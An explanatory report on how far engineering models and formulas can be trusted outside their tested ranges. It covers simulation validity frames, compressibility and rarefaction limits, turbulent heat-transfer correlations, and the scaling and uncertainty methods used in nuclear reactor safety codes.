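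Braun and colleagues concede that coupling can produce behaviour that no one could predict from the separate domains, and that connections between simulation programs can add delays. They suggest monitors that check the contracts during or after a run. These can detect when a model leaves its domain, but they can detect the 20-metre error only if someone has also written a guarantee about position. The coupled system therefore needs its own validation. *Automatic Reuse, Adaption, and Execution of Simulation Experiments via Provenance Patterns* (2021) describes the common practice of repeating the individual models' validation experiments on the combined model.

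A design chosen using a model also needs a frame. In *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Biglari, Denil and Gomes simulated a car driving over a bump with springs of different stiffness, and scored how well the suspension smoothed the ride. Springs of 12,000 newtons per metre were best at low speeds and springs of 35,000 at high speeds. An engineer who has simulated only low speeds can recommend the softer spring only for those speeds, even if the model is valid at all speeds. The limits also need to be copied accurately. A table in the paper assigns the softer spring to speeds below 25 metres per second, with a guaranteed score of 0.65, give or take 0.05, but a formula extends its use to 30 metres per second, where the simulated score is 0.58, below that range.

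### Validity as reaching the same decision

So far the tolerance has applied to a model's output. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, propose comparing decisions instead. Let m_h be a detailed model, m_s a cheaper one, and D the rule that turns a model's output into a decision. The cheaper model is valid in the set

V = { x ∈ F : D(m_s(x)) = D(m_h(x)) }

where F contains the situations x that satisfy known constraints, such as a minimum speed. For numerical decisions, the two only have to agree within a tolerance. This can make the domain larger without doing harm. If the nearest car behind is 150 metres away and the cheaper model puts it at 200, the error is large, but changing lanes is probably safe in either case.

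Their experiment simulated a three-lane motorway with six cars around the controlled car. The detailed model ran a separate controller for every car, and the one that needed less computation assumed that each car's acceleration stays constant. For each surrounding car, a program varied the relative position, halving the interval each time, to find where the two models began to lead to different lane-change decisions. It then did the same for speed and acceleration.

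The result is a plot of the region where the constant-acceleration model is good enough. Biglari and Denil don't report how much computation this saves or how often the models disagree inside the region. The search assumes that if the constant-acceleration model is valid at one distance, it is valid at all greater distances, so it could miss a second area of disagreement farther away. The reference is itself a model, so agreement with it is not evidence about real traffic. Biglari and Denil acknowledge that real drivers may behave in ways the simulation doesn't include, and that a single case study isn't enough to generalise from.

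Two models can also agree on a decision while one of them is badly wrong about how safe it is. Suppose a car may change lanes if the gap to the car behind in the next lane will still be at least 30 metres after four seconds. That car is now 80 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second. The simpler model assumes the closing speed stays constant and predicts a gap of 40 metres. In the detailed model, the driver behind accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, which leaves 32 metres. Both models allow the lane change, so the simpler one counts as valid here.

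However, the margin over the minimum gap is 2 metres, not 10. An engineer who used the simpler model to decide how accurately the car must measure closing speed would allow an error of 2.5 metres per second, while the detailed model allows only 0.5. The models would also give different answers about whether the car keeps the minimum gap if that minimum were 35 metres instead of 30.

A decision-based domain is therefore tied to one decision rule, and engineers have to work it out again when the rule changes. Such a domain is reasonable if the model's output is used only in that rule. If anyone will also use the margin, D should return the margin itself, with a numerical tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the model that needs less computation would fail in this example, because its error is 8 metres. Using the margin this way makes the domain smaller and saves less computation.

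### Whether frames are worth the cost

Writing frames takes time, and the person who writes one is often not the person who benefits. Van Acker and colleagues accept that their method moves effort from testing to design, and expect the benefit to be clearest when engineers reuse components often. If a frame takes 40 hours to write and saves 10 hours at each reuse, four reuses make up for the time spent writing it. Van Acker and colleagues measured neither the writing time nor the time saved, so we don't know how many models are reused often enough to make up for the writing time. They also warn that wrong or incomplete entries lead to nonsensical or failed tests.

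Engineers can run fewer experiments by drawing more conclusions from each one. Biglari and Denil describe an example from earlier work by Cederbladh and colleagues. If a 15,220-kilogram machine can't brake safely on a 19-degree slope, braking will also fail with a heavier machine or a steeper slope, so nobody needs to test those cases. If a 22,330-kilogram machine passes at 6 degrees, lighter machines on gentler slopes will pass too. The 2025 paper by Cederbladh and colleagues presents software that uses this reasoning to look for an answer in past experiments before anyone runs a new one.

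This only works if the physical rule is right, and the one in that paper's example is wrong. Its formula for a train's stopping distance treats the total braking force as the deceleration, without dividing by the train's mass, so heavier trains appear to stop in a shorter distance. With the same brakes, a heavier train needs a longer distance. Software that relied on the formula could approve heavy trains based on tests with light ones.

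Mittal, Vangheluwe and Blouin argue in *A Framework for Managing Conceptual Traceability in Simulation Experiments* that electronic lab notebooks and similar systems turn recording experiments into an administrative chore. Their own software stores each experiment in a structured form, along with the reasons for it, but so far they have tried it only on simple cases such as an electronic filter.

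A group of French and German car companies developed a lighter kind of record, the Model Identity Card, which is a table of a simulation model's essential properties. Mittal and colleagues criticize the card because its entries are plain text with no links to the experiments behind them. A reader can't tell whether an upper limit is where the model failed or where the tests stopped. For the resistor, adding the five temperatures, the result at each and the tolerance would take only a few more lines.

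## Ranges derived from physics and ranges fitted to data

Some declared ranges, like the pendulum's, come from theory, and others come from the measurements used to fit a formula. The two kinds can look identical in a handbook, but only the ranges from theory come with an estimate of how fast the error grows.

### Limits from a neglected effect

Engineers often treat moving air as incompressible, meaning that its density stays constant, because this makes the flow much easier to calculate. How wrong this is depends on the Mach number M, which is the speed of the flow V divided by the speed of sound. The derivation in NASA's *Role of the Mach Number* starts from the conservation of momentum and arrives at

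dρ/ρ = −M² dV/V

where dρ and dV are small changes in the density ρ and the speed V. At Mach 0.3, M² is 0.09, so a 1% change in speed changes the density by only 0.09%. For air that comes to rest against the nose of an aircraft, the small changes add up to about M²/2 if the speed of sound stays constant. At Mach 0.3 that is 0.09/2 = 0.045, or 4.5%. The full formula, which lets the speed of sound vary, gives 4.6%.

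A tolerance of ε in density permits Mach numbers up to √(2ε), so a user who accepts only a 1% change is limited to Mach 0.14, or about 48 metres per second at sea level. The estimate also shows roughly how much the density changes beyond that limit. At Mach 0.6 it gives 18%, and the full formula gives 19%. The estimate is poor by Mach 1, where it gives 50% instead of 58%.

The error is smaller for pressure. Aircraft measure airspeed from the rise in pressure when air comes to rest in a tube. At Mach 0.3 the constant-density formula understates this rise by about M²/4, or 2.3%, which makes the calculated airspeed about 1% too high.

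A small Mach number limits only the density changes that come from speed. If a heater warms air from 20 to 50 °C, the air loses 9% of its density however slowly it moves. In a long duct, friction lowers the pressure and therefore the density, so SAE International's *AIR1168/1A Thermodynamics of Incompressible and Compressible Fluid Flow* (2019) relates the error from assuming constant density to both the speed and the duct's loss coefficient, a measure of how much pressure is lost in the duct.

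Treating a gas as a continuous fluid ignores its individual molecules. Whether this is acceptable depends on the Knudsen number Kn, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the size of the channel or object. Engineers commonly use the ordinary fluid equations up to Kn = 0.01, above which the gas noticeably slips along walls. In a round pipe, with Kn based on the diameter, slip increases the flow by a fraction of about 8Kn, so a user who took Kn itself as the error would get a figure about eight times too small. The usual limit therefore allows an error of about 8% in the flow, and a user who needs 1% has to stop at Kn = 0.00125. In air at sea level, molecules travel about 0.07 micrometres between collisions, so these limits correspond to pipes 7 and 56 micrometres wide.

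Physicists use the same reasoning for *effective theories*, which describe events at low energies and leave out details that matter only at high energies. Those details become important at an energy called the breakdown scale, Λ, and the error at energy E is typically some power of E/Λ. In Fermi's theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, the particles interact at a single point, whereas in the modern theory they exchange a W boson, whose mass is equivalent to about 80 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The error in the interaction strength in Fermi's theory is therefore about (E/80 GeV)², where E is the energy transferred. This is 1% at 8 GeV and about two parts in a million at 0.1 GeV, which is roughly the most energy that a muon's decay can transfer.

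The breakdown scale is harder to find when nobody knows the fuller theory. Fermi's theory predicts probabilities above 100% at several hundred GeV, so physicists could tell that it had to fail at or below that energy. It fails at much lower energies, around the mass of the W boson.

### Formulas fitted to measurements

For turbulent flow in a pipe, no such simple estimate tells an engineer how much heat the fluid will carry away from the wall. Engineers use *correlations*, which are formulas fitted to experiments, and the computer codes for reactor safety contain many of them. These correlations usually relate three dimensionless numbers:

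- The *Reynolds number*, Re = VD/ν, combines the speed V, the pipe's diameter D and the fluid's viscosity ν. Flow in a pipe is usually smooth, or laminar, below about 2,300 and fully turbulent above about 10,000.
- The *Prandtl number*, Pr = ν/α, compares the viscosity with the rate α at which heat spreads through the fluid. It is about 0.7 for air, 5 for warm water and in the hundreds for thick oils.
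- The *Nusselt number*, Nu = hD/k, measures the heat transfer. Here h is the heat flow per unit area for each degree between wall and fluid, and k is the fluid's thermal conductivity.

Flows with the same Reynolds and Prandtl numbers have nearly the same Nusselt number if the pipes have the same shape and similar heating. An engineer can therefore use measurements on one liquid in a small pipe to predict the behaviour of another liquid in a large one. Here the Reynolds and Prandtl numbers identify the conditions under which someone has taken measurements, whereas the Mach number measures a neglected effect.

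The best-known correlation, named after Dittus and Boelter, is

Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8 Pr^0.4

for a fluid that the wall heats. For a fluid that the wall cools, the exponent of Pr is 0.3. Gnielinski's correlation of 1976 is more complicated:

Nu = (f/8)(Re − 1000)Pr / [1 + 12.7 √(f/8) (Pr^(2/3) − 1)]

where f is the pipe's friction factor. For smooth pipes, f = (0.79 ln Re − 1.64)^(−2).

Sources disagree on where these formulas hold. The table compares the ranges listed in BYU's course handout *Internal Flow*, a heat-transfer textbook from MIT (2024), and *Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow* by Meyer, Everts and colleagues (2019).

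| Source | Dittus-Boelter | Gnielinski |
|---|---|---|
| BYU | Re above 10,000; Pr 0.7 to 160 | Re 3,000 to 5 million; Pr 0.5 to 2,000 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Re 3,000 to 1 million; Pr 0.7 to 120 | Re 2,300 to 1 million; Pr 0.6 to 100,000 |
| MIT | No limits on Re; errors given for Pr 0.67 to 100 | Re 2,300 to 5 million; Pr 0.6 to 100,000 |

Gnielinski put the lower limit at 2,300 in 1976 and at 4,000 in 2013, according to Jaćimović and Genić (2026) in *A New Approach to Correlate Heat Transfer Data for Turbulent Flow*. The formulas vary too. According to the MIT textbook, Dittus and Boelter's own constant for heating was 0.0243, and Williams, in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*, traces the modern version to another researcher, McAdams. A range copied from one source may therefore not apply to a formula copied from another.

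### A case at Reynolds number 4,000

Suppose a coolant flows through a hot pipe at Re = 4,000 and Pr = 5. Dittus-Boelter gives

Nu = 0.023 × 761 × 1.90 = 33.3

For Gnielinski, f is 0.0414, so

Nu = (0.00518 × 3,000 × 5) / (1 + 12.7 × 0.0720 × 1.924) = 28.2

By BYU's limits, this case is outside the range of Dittus-Boelter and inside Gnielinski's. Dittus-Boelter gives a figure 18% higher than Gnielinski's, so it predicts better cooling. If it predicts the wall to be 50 degrees hotter than the coolant, Gnielinski predicts 59 degrees for the same heat flow. Dittus-Boelter therefore underestimates the wall temperature, which is unsafe for anyone who has to keep the wall from overheating.

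Gnielinski's formula is also a fit, so this comparison doesn't prove that it is right. The MIT textbook puts its accuracy at within 20% for more than 90% of the liquid data, so an 18% difference alone is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from Meyer and colleagues, who made 1,180 measurements with Reynolds numbers from 2,445 to 220,800 and Prandtl numbers from 3 to 10. Their own formula matches 95% of them to within 10%. It gives 27.6 in this case, which supports Gnielinski and implies that Dittus-Boelter is about 21% too high.

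If the wall cools the fluid instead, the exponent of 0.3 lowers the Dittus-Boelter result to 28.4, within 1% of Gnielinski's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since Gnielinski's basic formula is the same for heating and cooling.

Dittus-Boelter gets much worse farther below its range. A power of Re is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, but Allan Colburn noticed in the 1930s that measurements drop below the line when Re is under about 10,000. Gnielinski's term Re − 1000 bends his curve downwards to follow them. At Re = 2,000, the flow in a long pipe is normally laminar, with a Nusselt number of 4.36 if the heating is uniform. Dittus-Boelter gives 19.1, more than four times as high. The formula has no equivalent of M²/2 from which a user could estimate this error.

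### Why separate ranges mislead

Declared ranges for Re and Pr together describe a rectangle, but the experiments may cover only part of it. The next table gives the conditions that Meyer and colleagues list for experiments that Morris and Whitman published in 1928, in which a hot pipe heated four liquids.

| Liquid | Reynolds number | Prandtl number |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 10,107 to 38,816 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
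| Gas oil | 2,282 to 30,011 | 32.8 to 47.2 |
| Straw oil | 754 to 13,145 | 57.7 to 224 |
| Light motor oil | 620 to 4,303 | 203 to 782 |

The Reynolds number (Re) ranges from 620 to 38,816 and the Prandtl number (Pr) from 2.9 to 782. A flow with Re = 30,000 and Pr = 500 falls within both ranges, but the only liquid with a Prandtl number near 500 was the motor oil, which never exceeded Re = 4,303. Thick oils have high Prandtl numbers, and pushing them through a pipe fast enough to reach a high Reynolds number takes a lot of pressure.

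Multiplying the Reynolds number by the Prandtl number cancels the viscosity and leaves Re × Pr = VD/α, which depends on the speed and the pipe but hardly at all on the oil's viscosity. Hot oil is thinner, so each oil's highest Reynolds number should go with its lowest Prandtl number. Multiplying those two values gives about 980,000 for gas oil, 760,000 for straw oil and 870,000 for motor oil. The upper edge of the oil data is therefore close to the line Re × Pr = 1 million, which runs diagonally across a chart with logarithmic axes. The flow with Re = 30,000 and Pr = 500 has a product of 15 million, far outside the data.

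Adding the limit Re × Pr < 1 million to the separate ranges would describe these oil experiments much better. With more than two variables, the part of the box formed by the ranges that contains no data is usually larger, and this problem also affects learned surrogates.

Some published ranges extend beyond all the available data. Meyer and colleagues know of no turbulent experiments with a Prandtl number above 276, and the highest Reynolds number in the data they list is 401,600. They conclude that limits such as Re = 5 million and Pr = 100,000 came from extrapolation. Jaćimović and Genić's collection of turbulent data reaches a Prandtl number of 340, but the highest limit in the first table is about 300 times that.

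A flow can also be well within the range of the data and differ in some other way. In one example in the MIT textbook, water flows through a 12-centimetre pipe at Re = 412,300. Changing the wall from smooth to rough, with bumps of 0.36 millimetres, raises h from 8,400 to 15,800 watts per square metre per degree, while Re and Pr stay the same. In one of the book's exercises, the flow in a very quiet laboratory stays laminar at a Reynolds number of about 13,000 until someone switches on an air compressor. The vibrations make the flow turbulent, and the heat transfer rises to about thirty times the value for laminar flow in a long pipe. The book therefore advises readers to check for differences in roughness, vibration and pipe shape, and to look for a plot of the actual data points. It calls extrapolation beyond the dimensionless ranges "generally never safe".

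### Measured errors beyond the range

The evidence on extrapolation is more mixed than that advice suggests. Meyer and colleagues fitted their formula to Prandtl numbers from 3 to 10, then compared it with older measurements at Prandtl numbers from 0.47 to 276. The average deviation rose from 4.4% on their own data to 15% on the older data. But it was only 11% for the 216 measurements on gases and 9% for the 87 at high Prandtl numbers, which are the farthest from the fitted range. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from scatter in the older experiments, whose uncertainties are unknown. The formula's exponent for the Prandtl number also agrees with earlier research on fluids with Prandtl numbers from 0.46 to 346, so the extrapolation had some support beyond the fitted data.

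Dittus-Boelter overpredicts heat transfer in liquid metals, which have much lower Prandtl numbers than water or oil. In another example from the MIT textbook, a lead-bismuth alloy with a Prandtl number of about 0.042 flows through a heated pipe with Re × Pr = 4,470. A formula fitted to liquid metals gives a Nusselt number of 24.2, while Dittus-Boelter would give 68, nearly three times as much. Liquid metals conduct heat so well that the slow layer next to the wall, which controls heat transfer in water and oil, matters much less. The measurement behind this example was about 30% below later experiments, partly because the wall was only a few degrees hotter than the metal, a difference too small to measure easily. A correlation fitted to measurements like this one would be wrong even inside its range.

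Some declared limits are stricter than necessary. Petukhov's correlation has a lower limit of Re = 10,000, but Meyer and colleagues found that it also predicted most of their turbulent-flow measurements below that limit well. Its average error on all their data was 8.5%, compared with 8.0% for the Gnielinski correlation and 14% for Dittus-Boelter. These averages include conditions inside and outside each correlation's range, so they don't show how much of the error comes from extrapolation.

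A formula can also be inaccurate inside its stated range. Jaćimović and Genić tested Gnielinski's formula on 915 measurements with Reynolds numbers of at least 4,000. The root-mean-square error was 21.8%, and the largest error was 89%. Some of the largest errors may belong to gases with Prandtl numbers as low as 0.18, which is below Gnielinski's limit. But low Reynolds numbers don't explain the general inaccuracy, because the root-mean-square error was slightly larger, 22.7%, for measurements with Reynolds numbers above 10,000.

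### Range checks in software

A program can check whether a formula's inputs are within range every time it uses the formula. Modelica, a language for modeling physical systems, does this with *assertions*, conditions that the software tests during a simulation. The documentation from Modelica (2020) describes two levels of assertion. An error stops the simulation, which suits a limit beyond which the formula has no meaning, while a warning lets the simulation continue. For example, if a formula for a fluid's properties is accurate from 250 to 400 kelvin and still reasonable from 200 to 500, its author can set a warning at the inner limits and an error at the outer ones.

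For Dittus-Boelter, the checks might be:

```
assert(Re > 10000, "Re is below the declared range", AssertionLevel.warning);
assert(Re > 2300, "Flow is probably laminar");
assert(Re*Pr < 1e6, "Outside the 1928 oil data", AssertionLevel.warning);
```

The third line takes no more work than the others, so the diagonal edge of the data is easy to enforce once someone has found it.

The standard formulas for water and steam in the power industry also have temperature and pressure limits that depend on each other. The international association that publishes the formulas divides their range into regions, each with its own equation, and keeps the mismatch at the boundaries small (IAPWS, 2018). The formulas hold at pressures up to 100 megapascals for temperatures up to 800 °C, but only up to 50 megapascals from 800 to 2,000 °C. Steam at 900 °C and 80 megapascals is therefore out of range, even though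 900 °C is within range at lower pressures and 80 megapascals is within range at lower temperatures. The limits can also depend on the property being calculated. In the steam-table app described in Hochschule Zittau/Görlitz's *International Steam Tables*, the general temperature limit is 2,000 °C, but the limit for transport properties such as viscosity is 900 °C.

These steam formulas are a fast approximation to a more detailed formulation, so testing them against it needs only a computer. IAPWS calculated the average deviations using 10 to 100 million points, depending on the property, spread evenly over the range. Unlike the pipe data, these points leave no corner of the range empty, but the comparison can't reveal errors in the detailed formulation itself.

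Stopping at every violation isn't always sensible, because software often finds an answer by trial and error, and a trial value can be out of range even when the final answer is not. Users can therefore often choose what happens. Plexim's *Assert Range*, a range check in a simulation program for electrical systems, can ignore a violation, issue a warning, pause the simulation or stop it, and some checks may be off during automated runs. A warning is hard to act on if it lacks detail. In an old bug report for OpenModelica, a program that runs Modelica models, a user complained about a warning that a variable was probably too big, because it didn't identify which of three components the variable came from or when the problem occurred.

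Other software avoids the problem by switching formulas. Altair's *Gnielinski Combo* uses a laminar formula at low Reynolds numbers, Gnielinski's turbulent formula at high ones and a straight-line interpolation in between. By default, it interpolates only from Re = 2,185 to 2,415, whereas Gnielinski later recommended interpolating from 2,300 to 4,000. At Re = 3,000 and Pr = 5, the default settings therefore apply the turbulent formula, which gives a Nusselt number of 20, while interpolating over Gnielinski's wider range gives about 14 for a long, uniformly heated pipe.

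## Scaled experiments: carrying reactor codes to full size

The computer codes that predict reactor accidents contain many correlations like those for pipe flow, and engineers can check the range of each one separately. They also need evidence that the whole code is accurate for a full-size reactor. They can't collect this evidence directly for severe accidents, because it would be too dangerous to break a main coolant pipe in a working power station and measure how hot the fuel gets. Engineers therefore test the codes on smaller facilities and extrapolate to the full-size plant.

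Much of this work concerns the large-break loss-of-coolant accident in a pressurized water reactor. In normal operation, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the fuel, which sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If one of the largest pipes breaks, the accident has three stages:

- During *blowdown*, the pressure collapses and most of the water boils or rushes out of the break. The nuclear chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel.
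- During *refill*, emergency systems inject cold water. To reach the bottom of the reactor vessel, it has to fall through the *downcomer*, a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core.
- During *reflood*, the water rises through the core and cools the fuel.

The main property of interest is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that any part of the cladding reaches.

### From prescribed assumptions to stated uncertainty

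US rules that took effect in 1974 limit the peak cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), as well as how much of the cladding may oxidize and how much hydrogen may form. At first, to show compliance, plant owners had to use a calculation with prescribed pessimistic assumptions, such as 1.2 times the standard figure for the heat from radioactive decay. Because these assumptions pushed the predicted temperature up, owners did not have to state how accurate the calculation was.

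The pessimism could be large. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an early study in which removing five of these assumptions, one after another, lowered the predicted peak temperature during reflood by about 390 degrees Celsius. Owners who could show that their fuel would stay cooler than the old calculation predicted might be able to raise a plant's power or refuel it less often.

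In August 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a second option, which let owners use a realistic calculation if they quantified its uncertainty and included it when they compared the result with the limit. The limits stayed the same. The rule does not set a maximum error for the code, so an inaccurate code can be acceptable if the predicted temperature plus the uncertainty is still below 1,204 °C.

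### The fourteen steps

The NRC and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty method (CSAU) to show how an owner could quantify that uncertainty. Boyack and colleagues presented it in October 1988, and NRC's *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Application of Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty Evaluation* (1989) gave the full account. The method has three elements and fourteen steps.

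| Element | Steps |
|---|---|
| Requirements and code capabilities | 1. Specify the accident. 2. Choose the plant. 3. Identify and rank the physical processes. 4. Freeze one version of the code. 5. Collect its documentation. 6. Decide whether the code can represent the accident. |
| Assessment and ranging of parameters | 7. Choose the tests. 8. Divide the plant into cells for the calculation. 9. Measure the code's error on the tests. 10. Work out how the error depends on size. |
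| Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis | 11. Work out the effect of the reactor's initial state. 12. Run the plant calculation with varied inputs. 13. Combine the biases and uncertainties. 14. State the total uncertainty. |

The resulting statement covers one accident in one plant, calculated with one version of the code. Analysts freeze the version because a later change could alter the errors found in the tests. They also have to divide the test facilities and the plant into cells in the same way, since a different division can give a different answer.

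### Ranking the processes and checking the code

Quantifying the uncertainty of every process in an accident would cost too much, so in step 3 experts list the processes in each part of the plant and rank them by their effect on the property of interest. The result is a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). The NRC has also used PIRTs to judge whether existing data, planned experiments and codes are adequate for fuel that has spent a long time in the reactor.

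The team behind CSAU demonstrated it on a large break in a Westinghouse plant with four coolant loops. The break was in a cold leg, a pipe that returns cooled water to the vessel. The experts identified more than forty phenomena and ranked six groups of them highly. In step 6 the team compared these with what the chosen code, TRAC-PF1/MOD1, could represent.

| Highly ranked process | What the team found or did |
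|---|---|
| Flow out of the break | Varied it in the plant calculation |
| Heat stored in the fuel, and the fuel's response | Varied several inputs, such as the fuel's thermal conductivity |
| Pumps carrying a mixture of steam and water | Varied the pump's performance |
| Steam binding, in which steam pressure slows the reflood | Found a poor model of water droplets leaving the core, and added a bias |
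| Coolant bypass, in which injected water leaves through the break before it reaches the core | Found correlations that did not allow properly for size, and added a bias |
| Gas that does not condense, such as nitrogen | Found no model of gas dissolved in the water, and added a bias |

The comparison depends on good documentation. For each correlation in the code, CSAU requires a document that gives its source, data, accuracy and applicability to plant conditions, and says whether it can be scaled up. This is much like keeping a validity frame for every formula. A missing model didn't disqualify TRAC, because the team could estimate a bound on the effect of the omission and add that to the result.

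### Matching a small facility to a plant

A small facility behaves like a large one if the relevant dimensionless groups, such as the Reynolds and Prandtl numbers for pipe flow, have the same values in both. Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues (2016) explain in *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling* that the combined flows of steam and water in a reactor accident involve too many groups for designers to match them all. Designers instead match the groups for the most important processes, which change from one stage of the accident to the next.

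Coolant bypass is a good example. Steam that rushes up the downcomer can hold up the water that should fall through it. One dimensionless group compares the push of the steam with the weight of the water:

J = V √(ρₛ / (g w (ρ_w − ρₛ)))

Here V is the upward speed of the steam, ρₛ and ρ_w are the densities of steam and water, g is the acceleration due to gravity and w is the width of the gap. In small channels, steam holds back nearly all the water once J reaches roughly 0.5 to 1.

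Suppose a facility has the same height and pressure as the plant but 1/100 of its volume and power. Its horizontal dimensions are then 1/10 of the plant's, so a gap of 25 centimetres becomes 2.5. The steam flow and the area it passes through are both 1/100 of the plant's, so the steam speed is the same. The ratio of the two values of J is therefore

J_model / J_plant = √(25 / 2.5) ≈ 3.2

If J is 0.3 in the plant, water can still fall, but in the test facility J is 0.95 and hardly any water gets down, so the facility exaggerates the bypass.

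The designers could match J by cutting the steam flow to 32%, but then the steam would take about three times as long to escape, while the fuel would heat up at the normal rate. The narrow gap also has ten times as much hot metal surface per litre of water, so more of the water boils on its way down.

Engineers call such mismatches *scaling distortions*. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023), in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling*, define a distortion as any difference between a value in the plant and the corresponding value in an experiment or calculation. They report that specialists still disagree about how much distortion is acceptable. The usual measures compare dimensionless groups and don't show how many degrees a distortion adds to the peak cladding temperature.

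### What small tests got wrong about coolant bypass

Bestion and colleagues recount that in early tests at Semiscale, a small facility in Idaho, nearly all the water from the emergency tanks went straight out of the break during blowdown. This alarming result was followed by years of research, including tests at UPTF, a German facility that reproduced a reactor vessel at full size without nuclear fuel. These tests confirmed that the width of the downcomer strongly affects how much water gets through.

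For the CSAU demonstration, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory compared TRAC with bypass tests at 1/15, 2/15, 1/5 and full scale. The code predicted too much water reaching the bottom of the vessel in the small facilities and too little at full scale. An analyst with only the small tests would have concluded that TRAC overestimated cooling and corrected its plant prediction in the wrong direction. With the full-scale data, the team lowered the predicted reflood temperatures by 19 degrees Celsius.

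Tests at several small sizes can show a trend, but extending the trend to the plant assumes that the same physics controls the flow at every size. Mascari and colleagues conclude from the bypass research that flow patterns can change in larger facilities in ways that extrapolation cannot predict. In a wide downcomer, for instance, water can pour down on one side while steam rises on the other. Full-size tests of single components are therefore the best evidence on such processes. Smaller tests are enough where engineers know which way size affects the result. Bestion and colleagues give the example of pumps, which lose less performance to steam as they get larger, so data from one-third-scale tests can represent the full-size pump.

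Small facilities that reproduce the whole system are still useful for revealing processes that a code leaves out. In a test at the LOBI facility in Italy in the 1980s, operators injected cold water into the outer side of an empty steam generator, which cools the reactor's main circuit. The water took a few minutes to reach the bottom because it boiled on the hot walls. A code had predicted that water would collect there soon after injection began. In the code's calculation the core cooled down again, but in the test the cladding became so hot that the facility's protection system cut the power. The test exposed an error in the code, but it couldn't show how long the delay would be in a real plant, where the amount of hot wall per litre of water is smaller.

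Boyack and colleagues use whole-system tests only as supporting evidence. They write that the measured errors "do not, in themselves, transfer directly to the full-size plant", but can show whether the plant analysis has reasonable trends and magnitudes.

### Combining the uncertainties

The demonstration varied seven inputs for the blowdown peak, including the fuel's thermal conductivity, the flow out of the break and the performance of the pumps. The team assumed that every value within an input's range was equally likely, because the literature supported no particular distribution. TRAC was too slow to run thousands of times, so they used it to calculate 184 peak temperatures and fitted a simple formula, called a response surface, to the results. They drew 50,000 random combinations of inputs and used the formula to estimate the mean peak temperature and the temperature that 95% of the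 peaks fell below.

Finally, they added the biases for effects that they had not varied. Rounded to the nearest degree Celsius, the results were as follows.

| | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 628 | 526 | 403 |
| 95% value | 786 | 759 | 724 |
| Total of the biases | 61 | 47 | 131 |
| 95% value with biases | 847 | 806 | 856 |

The highest figure, 856 °C (1,572 °F), is about 350 degrees below the limit. Without the biases, the blowdown peak would have been the highest, so anyone relying on the sampling alone would have picked the wrong stage of the accident as the hottest. The two largest biases at the second reflood peak were 89 degrees for a badly implemented heat-transfer correlation and 59 degrees for steam binding. Both come from defects in the code, and Boyack and colleagues note that better models would remove them.

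The 95% figure depends on the ranges and distributions the team chose. It is not a measured frequency, because nobody has a collection of real accidents to compare it with.

Most later analyses replaced the response surface with a simpler statistical argument based on a formula by Samuel Wilks. Each run of the full code uses a random value for every uncertain input. Let T be the temperature that 95% of possible runs stay below. The chance that n runs all stay below T is 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for 59 runs. An analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the highest of 59 results is at least T. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so analysts can vary dozens of inputs at once.

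### Many teams, one accident

BEMUSE, an international programme that ran from 2004 to 2010, tested how well such methods work when different people apply them. Most of the teams used Wilks's formula. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) summarizes the results. Ten teams first analysed L2-5, a test in which operators had simulated a complete break of a cold leg at LOFT, an experimental facility with a nuclear core. Each team gave an uncertainty band for four quantities.

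| Quantity | Width of the bands | Bands that contained the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| First peak cladding temperature | 138 to 471 °C | 9 of 10 |
| Second peak cladding temperature | 127 to 599 °C | 9 of 10 |
| Time when the emergency tanks began injecting | 0.7 to 15.5 seconds | 6 of 10 |
| Time when the whole core had cooled | 10 to more than 78 seconds | 10 of 10 |

Each band was supposed to leave at most 5% of the possible results above it and 5% below, so about 90% of the bands should contain the measurement. In fact, 34 of the 40 did, or 85%. This is only weak support for the methods, because all forty comparisons rest on four measurements from one decades-old test whose results were available to the teams. Some of the bands were also so wide that they were almost certain to contain the measurement. Others were too narrow. For the injection time, nine of the ten bands were at most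 5.1 seconds wide, and four of these ended before the measured time. The University of Pisa explicitly allowed for errors in the timing of the pressure drop, and its 15.5-second band contained the measurement.

The programme then moved to a full-size plant, the closed Zion power station in Illinois. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant Large Break Loss* (Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues, 2011) reports that fourteen groups took part in the uncertainty analysis. The coordinators recommended a common list of 20 uncertain inputs, partly because the LOFT bands had differed so much. Even so, all fourteen bands overlapped only between 948 and 965 °C. A single narrow or off-centre band can shrink the overlap, so the 17-degree range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. But the teams' central estimates also differed by up to 141 degrees, and three teams left out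 the uncertainty in the code's own models.

No measurement exists for this accident at Zion, so nobody can say which bands were right. Glaeser and colleagues consider the methods mature enough for licensing and attribute much of the spread to the codes, the input ranges and the users' experience. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a regulator who receives only one team's analysis, because the differences between teams add uncertainty that one team's band doesn't necessarily include.

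All the central estimates for Zion were also above 856 °C, the final figure in the CSAU demonstration, although both plants are four-loop Westinghouse designs. The results don't contradict each other, because the plants have different fuel assemblies and the Zion analysis assumed that the high-pressure emergency pumps did not work. The difference shows why a result for one plant and accident shouldn't be reused for another without a new analysis.

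### Expert judgement and missing processes

Critics of CSAU most often object that the ranking rests on opinion. Meyer, who worked at the NRC, describes the tables as a structured way of obtaining expert opinions, and Glaeser and colleagues add that the tables take many hours of expert time. Boyack and colleagues answer that the experts have to justify and document their rankings, and that outside reviewers check them. This makes mistakes easier to find, although reviewers with the same training as the experts may overlook the same process.

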